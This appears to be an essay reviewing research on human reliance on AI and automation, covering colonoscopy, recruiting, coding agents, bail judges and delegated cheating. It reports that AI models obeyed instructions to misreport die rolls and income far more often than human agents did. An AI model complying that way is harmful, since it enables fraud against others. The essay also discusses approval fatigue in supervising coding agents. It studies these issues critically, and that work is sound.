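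Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause than either colonoscopy study, but a quiz straight after the task can't show how much either group would remember months later. The experiment also concerns skill that people never acquired rather than skill they lost. The Norwegian trial couldn't test this properly because it had no comparison group of inexperienced doctors who worked without AI throughout, and such doctors might have improved more over the same period.

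The fear of losing skill is therefore reasonable for learners but unproven for experts. These studies don't show that it raises anyone's criterion, because the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment didn't choose whether to have the assistant, and the colonoscopy studies measured what doctors found, not what they required of the AI.

### When refusing a good aid is sound

Suppose an aid gets 90% of cases right but is unavailable for 5 in every 100. A worker who stays in practice gets 80% right without it, and one who doesn't gets 60%. Suppose also that doing five cases by hand while the aid is working is enough to keep a worker in practice. The table shows her expected errors per 100 cases.

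| Cases by hand while the aid works | Errors with the aid | Errors by hand | Errors when the aid is unavailable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 2 | 1 | 11.5 |
| 95 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

She does five cases by hand, each time refusing an aid that is better than she is, but over all 100 cases she makes fewer errors than if she had always accepted the aid. An observer who looked only at those five cases would call it disuse. If she does more than ten by hand, practice adds more errors than it prevents, and if she refuses the aid altogether, she makes nearly twice as many errors as she needs to.

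In general, let *a* be the aid's score, *h* her score in practice and *h*₀ her score out of practice. If the aid is unavailable for *d* cases, doing *n* of the others by hand pays as long as it keeps her in practice and

*n*(*a* − *h*) < *d*(*h* − *h*₀)

Practice is worth more when errors without the aid are more serious. If each of them mattered five times as much as an ordinary error, she could do up to 50 cases by hand before practice did more harm than good. Practice is also worth more if she needs the skill to check the aid's answers. Suppose she and the aid together get 94% right while she is in practice, but only 90%, the same as the aid alone, when she is out of practice. Then, with ordinary errors, she could do up to 34 cases by hand. If the aid never fails and she adds nothing by checking it, practice has neither benefit, and the argument for it no longer holds.

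The argument also depends on how much skill she would lose. If *h*₀ equals *h*, as the Norwegian figures would suggest for experienced doctors, she gains nothing by refusing the aid, and refusing it would be an honest error about her own skill. For a trainee, *h*₀ may be much lower than the score she could reach with practice, and she has a whole career in which to benefit.

This kind of refusal differs from a raised criterion. A worker who wants practice does some cases by hand, however good the aid is, and uses the aid for the rest. A worker with a raised criterion refuses the aid on every case until it improves. Researchers could tell the two workers apart by offering them a better aid. The first would still do some cases by hand, while the second might start to rely on the aid. Pilots do something like the first worker. According to Vaishya and Vaish, American aviation regulators stress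 that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills, and airlines are expected to have them practise.

People can often stay in practice without refusing the aid. Vaishya and Vaish recommend that trainees form their own judgement before looking at the AI's, as Almog's workers had to. The aid can then still correct them, though this takes some extra time. The approach works for a diagnosis or a treatment plan but is harder during a colonoscopy, where the AI marks the screen as the doctor looks, so the doctor would have to examine the bowel twice.

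Practice can also harm people other than the worker. If a doctor misses a growth while practising, that patient is harmed, while the benefit goes to later patients. The worker's interest may also differ from her employer's. A programmer who learns a library by hand can take the knowledge to her next job, so she may want more practice than her present employer would choose to pay for.

### The missing experiment

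To learn whether fear for one's job raises the criterion, researchers would have to vary the threat at random and measure the criterion separately from beliefs. They could use Almog's task if, on each photograph where the worker and the AI disagree, the worker also estimated how likely her own answer is to be right and how likely the AI's is, before deciding whether to switch. The difference she requires between the two estimates before she switches is her margin, which is λ in Almog's model. Some workers would have a secure contract, and others would learn that the firm might use the AI to replace them. Within each group, the firm would see how often some workers switched but would not see this for the rest.

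The margins of the threatened workers, compared with those of secure workers under the same conditions, would then distinguish several explanations.

| What fear does | Margin when switching is hidden | Margin when switching is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts the criterion without the worker noticing | Larger | Larger |
| Makes the worker protect her job knowingly | No different | Larger |
| Makes the worker try to look adaptable | No different | Smaller |
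| Changes only what she believes about the AI | No different | No different |

In the last row, if fear made threatened workers underrate the AI, they would still use it less, but because of their lower estimates of it rather than their criterion.

Such an experiment would need many workers. Almog detected an eight-point change in switching with about 450, and detecting a change half as large would take roughly four times as many. The experiment would also raise ethical problems. Northwestern University's ethics committee worried that merely publishing workers' reliance on AI in their feedback could harm them. Almog therefore let the workers object, and left the information out for everyone after about 30% did. A committee would presumably be far more reluctant to let researchers threaten people's jobs. It might accept the reverse experiment, in which a firm that already plans to automate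 promises a randomly chosen group of staff that they will keep their jobs, and researchers test whether those workers begin to hold the machine to a lower standard.

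## Whether tedium and effort lower the criterion

Fear gives a worker a reason to demand too much of a machine, but tedium gives her the opposite incentive. Checking a machine's answers and doing the work by hand are both often dull, and a worker who wants to avoid both may accept answers that she would have questioned if checking them were easier.

The rule for a clear-headed user becomes simpler if a check always reveals the right answer. Let *k* be the effort a check costs her, and *v* how much more a correct answer is worth to her than a wrong one. She does better to leave an answer unchecked when

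*m* > 1 − *k*/*v*

If *v* is 100 and *k* is 5, her criterion for leaving answers unchecked is 0.95. If tedium raises *k* to 20, her criterion falls to 0.80, and she stops checking a machine that is right 90% of the time. Here *k* is only her own effort. If checks also take time from the rest of her job, leaving some answers unchecked may be best for the job too, as Moray argued about operators who rarely inspect a reliable machine.

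Tedium may lower an operator's criterion for trusting the machine, but she may also check less because she is tired, or because the machine is so reliable that checking it achieves little. These three explanations make different predictions.

| Why she checks less | Effect of a larger reward for accuracy | Effect of a rest | What careful checking would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her criterion has fallen | Checks more | None | Better results |
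| She is tired | Small | Checks better | Better results |
| Her trust is warranted | None | None | Too little to justify the time |

The contrasts aren't perfect, since a large enough reward can rouse a tired person. If her criterion has fallen, she may know it, or she may have persuaded herself that a lower standard is good enough.

### What a check is worth

The clearest evidence that effort matters comes from five maze experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted. To keep trust from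 affecting the results, they didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave no feedback after the practice rounds.

Checking an answer meant finding a path through the maze, so a bigger maze made checking harder. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Other participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and whenever the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, but participants accepted fewer wrong answers with it in mazes of 50 by 50, where it saved the most work. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") was harder to use, and participants who got it accepted about as many wrong answers as those who got no explanation.

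In one version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People don't seem to accept answers they know are wrong, so effort probably affects whether they find out that an answer is wrong.

Higher pay had the opposite effect to greater effort. In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when the bonus was larger. The same AI advised them throughout, and the researchers randomised which bonus came first, so neither fatigue nor a change in how much trust the AI warranted explains the difference well.

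A rough calculation suggests the participants were being sensible. If they expected the AI to get one maze in five wrong, as it had in practice, a perfect check was worth 0.2 cents at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. Participants in these experiments usually earned $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second, so a check was worth about half a second of their time at the low bonus and 30 seconds at the high one.

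In the last experiment, participants could give up part of a small payment to get the AI's explanation. They gave up about two cents more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, although they allow that people may weigh the pros and cons without being aware of it. Their results fit the view that users respond sensibly to what they stand to gain or lose. But the results don't rule out motivated reasoning, because someone who dreads a large maze might also persuade herself that the AI is right. The experiments also tested effort, which isn't the same as tedium, since some participants enjoyed the mazes and many dull tasks are easy.

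### Whether a better machine makes people careless

If people check a machine only when it falls below some criterion, improving it can make them stop checking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this mathematically. A recruiter can follow an AI's recommendation or make the effort to judge the candidate herself, in which case she is always right. If *k*/*v* is 0.2, her criterion is 0.80. She judges the candidate herself when the AI leaves her 75% sure, and so makes no mistakes, but she follows a better AI that leaves her 85% sure and is wrong 15% of the time.

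Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter one of three AIs or none, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications with feedback, and he analysed their decisions on the other 32. They earned their normal hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

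| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

The recruiters' figures are estimates that adjust for differences between the groups. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% AI fell "asleep at the wheel", but they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer. They may have been more alert, or they may have needed the time to decide what to do when they disagreed with the AI. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many times they clicked to open parts of an application.

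The difference in accuracy between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06) on a ten-point score that also counted how confident recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. One was described as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" with "some". This wording might have affected how hard recruiters worked.

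Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done much better by always following it. They made about 26 errors per hundred applications, and at most 15 of these can have come from accepting its mistakes. At least ten must have come from overruling it when it was right. This is disuse, which a low criterion can't cause. Even the recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong overruled it about 15% of the time. Those with more hiring experience gained less from this AI than the others, perhaps because they were more willing to trust their own judgement.

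The experiment can't show that effort lowered anyone's criterion, because recruiters were right 72% of the time on their own and even someone with the task-best criterion would have relied on an AI that was right 85% of the time. A test would need an AI that was worse than the recruiters and applications that varied in how tedious they were. The model has a similar problem because effort in it guarantees the right answer. Dell'Acqua argues that a more realistic version would have the same tension. But in that version the better AI can do harm only if people who make the effort would improve on it, and these recruiters didn't.

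### Looking without seeing

Working with a machine can also make people less attentive while they appear to work as hard as ever. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked for social loafing, which is making less effort in a team than alone. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and bad soldering, which took about 90 minutes. Roughly half the students worked alone. The others double-checked boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, and saw red marks around the defects it had found. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed 5 of the 24 defects in the last 80.

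The researchers blurred each image except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so that they could record how much of each board a student had looked at. Both groups uncovered about 90% of the boards and worked at about the same speed, taking 19 seconds an image at first and about 11 later. Both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Yet students who worked after the robot found on average only 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those who worked alone found 4.2 of the same five.

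Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They compare this to an earlier study in which most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

Students who had lowered their standards to escape a boring task would probably have skipped parts of the boards or finished sooner, but the robot group did neither. Fatigue alone doesn't explain the result either, because both groups had searched for equally long. But the students working alone had already had 72 unmarked defects to find, while the robot group had had none. After an hour with nothing left to find, people may be slow to recognise a defect even when they are trying.

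The robot group also had some reason to relax, since the robot had been right for an hour. If they kept its correct marks, they and the robot together found about 22 of the last 24 defects. Students working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment, or the equivalent of about 19 out of 24. But a fully attentive student would have caught more of what the robot missed, so double-checking still lost some of its value.

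The result needs replication, because the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also didn't ask students how many defects they thought the robot missed or how many misses they would tolerate, so the experiment is better evidence about attention than about the criterion.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

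The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a fellow, now presents his experiment as relevant to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. More recent evidence about such agents comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions between people and its AI models, including those in Claude Code, a program in which an agent writes code and runs commands for the user. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

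New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on the study. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of its steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

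The interruptions suggest that experienced users haven't simply stopped watching, but they don't show that these users supervise better. A new user can stop a bad command by refusing permission, while someone who has turned off the requests can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users stepped in less often overall. The percentages also don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

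Greater trust may not explain the whole change. According to Anthropic's text, which The Greek Courier reposted, some of it may come from users adjusting the settings to match their preference for independence as they get to know the product. People who dislike autonomous agents may also have stopped using the product long before their 750th session.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which uses separate data from real coding sessions, supports the idea that users remain involved. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts, even when they left all the coding to it. However, code changes written this way introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. Users may not notice a security flaw as easily as a broken button, because the program can still seem to work perfectly.

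Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence about approval. Users approve 97% of permission requests, which isn't careless in itself, because most of the commands are probably safe. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are still willing to disagree with it. A bad plan can waste hours, so *v* is larger for a plan than for a typical command, and reading the plan carefully is more likely to be worthwhile.

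To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. It could also reflect learning, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has reason to expect another. But fatigue can't explain why more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command early on. They may have had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. In that case *v* was close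 to zero, so hardly any check was worth the effort. Developers might be more careful with their own files.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it would be useful for researchers outside the company to repeat the test.

### Lower standards or better supervision

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission requests switched off, according to Anthropic. A user who starts this way isn't yet tired of answering them that day. She may think the agent is good enough to act alone, or she may accept more risk because she remembers how tedious the requests were.

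Turning off the requests may improve her supervision if she uses the time well. Suppose a session would produce 100 requests and she is willing to spend ten minutes supervising it. She could give each request six seconds, which is too little to judge a complicated command. She might catch more mistakes if she spent the ten minutes on the agent's plan and the finished code instead. She could keep the same standard for the finished work even though she had lowered her criterion for leaving a single command unchecked.

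Reviewing the code afterwards works only for mistakes that the user can still correct. It comes too late if the agent has deleted a database that has no backup or published a password. A user who has changed her strategy for good reasons should still want to check actions that she can't undo before the agent takes them. If she approves those without checking too, tedium has probably lowered her standards, unless she has good evidence that the agent rarely gets them wrong.

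Companies could look for this difference. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how quickly people approve an agent's proposals and how often they edit or reject them. It also recommends planting harmless but incorrect proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, to see whether reviewers notice. These measures can reveal that approval has become a formality, but they can't by themselves show whether a reviewer was tired or had decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. Missing a planted error also doesn't prove that she should have been checking more, for the reason Moray gave.

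## Whether the wish to pass on responsibility lowers the criterion

Suppose a doctor follows a program's advice, the advice is wrong, and her patient suffers for it. She may feel less responsible than if the treatment had been her own idea, and her colleagues or a court may blame her less. Both are consequences of having relied on the program, and she may not have thought about either beforehand. But she may also have followed the program because she expected to escape some of the blame, and only that expectation is a motive for relying on it.

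Evidence for one of these is therefore not evidence for the others. A doctor who follows a program for good medical reasons may be surprised that nobody blames her, while a court may hold another doctor fully liable even though she followed the program to avoid blame. A weaker sense of responsibility can also increase reliance without any wish to escape blame, because someone who doesn't feel that a result is hers has less reason to check it.

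The rule for a clear-headed user implies that the wish to pass on responsibility lowers her criterion only if she expects less blame for the machine's mistake than for her own.

### Feeling less responsible

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. One of her examples is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But Cummings suggests that busy staff who have seen it get many cases right may come to treat its answer as the default, and a doctor who ends life support could then tell himself that the computer made the decision.

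The buffer combines two effects. The first is distance. In Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, far more people refused to give electric shocks when they could see the person receiving them. Cummings expects that controlling weapons through a screen, from hundreds of miles away, will similarly weaken operators' resistance to harming people. The second is that people treat the machine as an agent that can share the responsibility. Pilots ask of their autopilot, "Why did it do that?", and in a small interview study by Friedman and Millett, computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors.

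Only the second effect involves passing on responsibility. A missile operator may find it easier to fire because he can't see the victims, even if he fully accepts that the decision was his. Cummings presents the buffer as a possibility that designers should guard against, and she has no data on whether doctors who use APACHE feel less responsible or end treatment sooner.

Studies of self-driving cars have looked at the feeling more directly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes one in which people who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware enough of the road to take back control. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency (roughly, the feeling of being in control) did not significantly affect whether they intended to take over when something went wrong. The researchers conclude that many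 users may feel encouraged to avoid their responsibility to intervene. But the results fit the information view at least as well, since a driver who thinks the car can handle problems sees little need to watch the road.

Feeling responsible doesn't guarantee careful work either, as the students who double-checked the robot's circuit boards in Cymek and colleagues' experiment showed.

### Whether other people blame them less

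Legal scholars once worried that doctors would avoid medical AI because following unusual advice could expose them to lawsuits. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how 2,000 American adults would judge such doctors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and with German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American juries are made up of laypeople.

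Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

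The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave, so each pair of columns compares the same treatment when the AI recommended it and when it did not.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
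| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In all six comparisons, participants rated the doctor higher when the AI had agreed with the treatment, although two of the differences could easily be due to chance. Among the American adults, the AI's agreement raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. That is about a quarter of the typical spread in their ratings, so the agreement gave the doctor modest protection from criticism.

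A doctor deciding what to do faces a different comparison, because the AI has already given its advice. If it recommends the standard dose and she rejects it, the American adults rate her 0.71 points lower, since she departs from both the AI and normal practice. If it recommends an unusual dose, she gets about the same rating whether she accepts or rejects it. The wish to avoid blame should therefore push her towards following the AI mainly when its advice is conventional. When she has good reason to think a patient needs something unusual, an AI recommendation of the standard dose makes it riskier for her to act on that judgement.

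Following a less reputable system might also fail to protect a doctor from blame. The AI in the story was a system that the hospital had installed and staff used routinely. Jurors might be much less forgiving of a doctor who had followed a chatbot on her phone. If so, the wish to pass on responsibility can lower her criterion only so far.

These experiments measured blame, not what doctors do to avoid it. Doctors have no reason to follow an AI for protection from blame if they don't expect it to protect them, and many radiologists seem not to expect much protection. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of the pressures on the profession, cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to be legally responsible for an AI system's mistakes, and another 41% wanted them to share that responsibility with the manufacturer. In another survey, of breast-imaging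 specialists, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Such fear could lead a radiologist to follow the AI or to distrust it. The review adds that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images, so a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI there leaves evidence that a lawyer could use against her.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

The best evidence about actual decisions comes from American judges. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. By law, judges must set the lowest bail that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. Many courts give them a risk score to help.

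A risk score gives a judge information about the defendant, and it may come with a recommendation that the judge can point to if the defendant later commits a crime. Courts usually introduce the score and the recommendation together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in which the score was introduced before the recommendation.

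From March 2011, officials in Kentucky used a checklist, mainly about criminal history, to score defendants from 0 to 24. They then phoned a judge, who usually decided on bail within a few minutes. They could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but not the exact score. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

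Albright analysed about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. Before the law, judges released about a third of defendants without money bail, although about 90% of all defendants were at low or moderate risk. After the law, such releases rose by about 15 percentage points (about 50%) in the low- and moderate-risk groups compared with the high-risk group, to which the recommendation didn't apply.

She then compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between 13 and 14 points, whose scores differed little. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail. Part of this gap came from two other differences. The judge heard the word "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants below the boundary, and those above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage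 points, so subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing, so part of the 6.2 points could come from new information. To estimate how much, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Being on the lower side raised the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges responded to the risk level the same way whenever they heard it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the boundary got release without money bail, so this is an increase of 30–40%.

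These bounds are less certain than they look, because the figures from before the law cover less than three months, but another comparison supports them. Judges hardly needed a checklist to see that people arrested for minor offences with no risk factors were low risk, yet release without money bail in this group rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

### Cover from blame, or something else

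Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly for judges. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, people can see that he made a mistake. If he keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody can find out what that person would have done outside. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court if released, *M* the blame the judge would get for it, *q* the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. In a simple version of her model, the judge demands money when

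*pM* > *qD*

Suppose *M* is 100, *D* is 20 and *q* is one half. The judge then demands money from anyone whose chance of reoffending or missing court is above 10%. If the recommendation lets him pass half the blame to the legislature, *M* falls to 50 and he demands money only above 20%. He now releases a defendant whose chance is 15%, although he has learned nothing new about the defendant.

The model shows how protection from blame could produce the result, but Albright had no measure of what judges feared or expected. She cites judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a Milwaukee case in which a man released on low bail killed someone. People were outraged partly because the bail didn't fit his risk assessment.

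The recommendation could have changed judges' decisions in other ways. Judges may have agreed with the legislature or felt obliged to respect its wishes. They may also have found it easier to accept the recommendation than to give even a short reason for rejecting it. And the recommendation may have contained information after all. Judges heard that a defendant's risk was "moderate", but not whether this meant a 10% or a 30% chance of trouble. They might have inferred from a law recommending release that the chance was fairly small.

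The effect also doesn't seem to depend on a machine. Albright cites research on sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which found that even recommendations officials had miscalculated affected the sentences judges gave. Kentucky's checklist involved little more than addition and was much simpler than the AI systems of 2026.

Elections provide another test because they change how much judges fear blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards their decisions returned to normal. Poor information can't easily explain this timing. Defendants reoffended and missed court about as often as before, so the extra detention seems to have achieved little.

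Fear of blame clearly affected these decisions, but the judges may not have been using the algorithm to shift that blame. Detaining a high-risk defendant is the safest choice for a judge who wants votes, whatever the algorithm recommends. The evidence would be stronger if judges were also more likely before an election to follow recommendations to *release* people, since the recommendation would then be their only defense against blame.

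Judges don't use the available cover consistently, either. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's findings, which concern the first bail decision rather than the number of people in jail. Many defendants can pay their bail, so releasing them without it doesn't reduce that number. But judges could have had cover in every low- and moderate-risk case, and many often declined it.

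Judges may also accept a recommendation more readily for some defendants than for others. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges follow recommendations inconsistently for different types of defendant, and that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. If judges wanted only to avoid blame, the same recommendation should have affected them similarly whoever the defendant was. Some may instead follow the recommendation when it supports what they already want to do and override it otherwise. They would then be using it to justify a decision they had already made, without changing how accurate they require the tool to be.

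It is also unclear whether the Kentucky judges' greater reliance was misuse, because Albright didn't measure whether defendants reoffended more after the change. The judges had been demanding money from most low- and moderate-risk defendants, perhaps because they feared blame for releasing the wrong person. If that fear had made them too strict, a recommendation that reduced it would have brought them closer to what the law requires.

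To isolate the effect of wanting protection from blame, researchers could give judges a recommendation in every case but enter it in the public record in only a random half. Judges who want that protection should follow the recommendation more often when it is public. Almog's freelancers, who wanted to look skilled, did the opposite, but a judge may care more about being able to defend a decision that goes wrong. People in many jobs want both to look skilled and to be able to defend their decisions, so making their reliance visible could raise or lower their criterion.

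### Cheating through a machine

People may also pass on responsibility for acts they know to be wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had participants report the results of ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point. Honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60, so participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

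In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them. The researchers randomly assigned those who gave instructions to one of three ways of doing so. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. Rates of honesty were very similar in both studies.

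| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose example reports | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell out a lie, so they can more easily keep thinking of themselves as honest.

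The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle position because they weren't sure what the dial did, but the researchers got similar results when the labels instead said how far the program should prioritise profit, which makes confusion about the wording less likely. The result for the rules is harder to explain away because they left no room for vagueness. About a quarter of the people who wrote them cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported the rolls themselves.

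The second study came closest to testing the motive, because participants could choose whether to delegate. If they delegated to avoid feeling responsible for cheating, more of them should have done so when the machine let them be vague. Köbis and colleagues predicted this, but about half delegated regardless of the kind of program. People took advantage of the dial once they were using it, but there is no sign that it made them more likely to delegate.

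People don't seem to find a machine much better than a person for this purpose. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more. In a fourth, about reporting income for tax, participants wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. When told to cheat fully, humans did so only about 25–40% of the time, while the AI models, which were older ones such as GPT-4, did so about 60–95% of the time. Someone who wants to cheat therefore has a practical reason to prefer a machine, apart from any wish to pass on the blame.

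After both delegating the task and doing it themselves in the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. The preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

These experiments are about what people ask a machine to do, not how competent they require it to be. The dial made participants more willing to cheat, but it didn't lead them to accept a less accurate program. Participants who cheated benefited most when the program's reports were wrong.

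### Asking a chatbot for a moral verdict

Some people ask AI to judge right and wrong for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic.

They first used an AI model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated how far each remaining user was handing value judgements to Claude. "None" meant that Claude helped users clarify their own values. "Mild" meant that users occasionally asked for Claude's opinion but kept the final say, and "moderate" meant that they regularly treated Claude as the judge of right and wrong. "Severe" meant that they systematically left moral judgement to Claude, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

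Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The rate is approximate, because the researchers checked the model's ratings by whether they came within one level of a human's. More than 95% of the ratings did, but the test is lenient because the scale has only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level in all but the severe cases.

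In the moderate and severe conversations, nearly all users asked for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few pushed back on the answers. Users most often asked about other people in their lives, including whether a partner was manipulative or abusive.

Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such conversations using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations in which users handed over value judgements to a moderate or severe degree got more positive ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and a good rating may only mean that they liked the answer.

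Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may strongly want to defer, but they can't tell from their data why users asked. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" may want to be told that she is right, or may want an outsider's opinion before she makes up her own mind. She could have either motive without expecting less blame. She may also rely on Claude because she thinks it is a good judge of such matters, in which case her criterion need not have changed.

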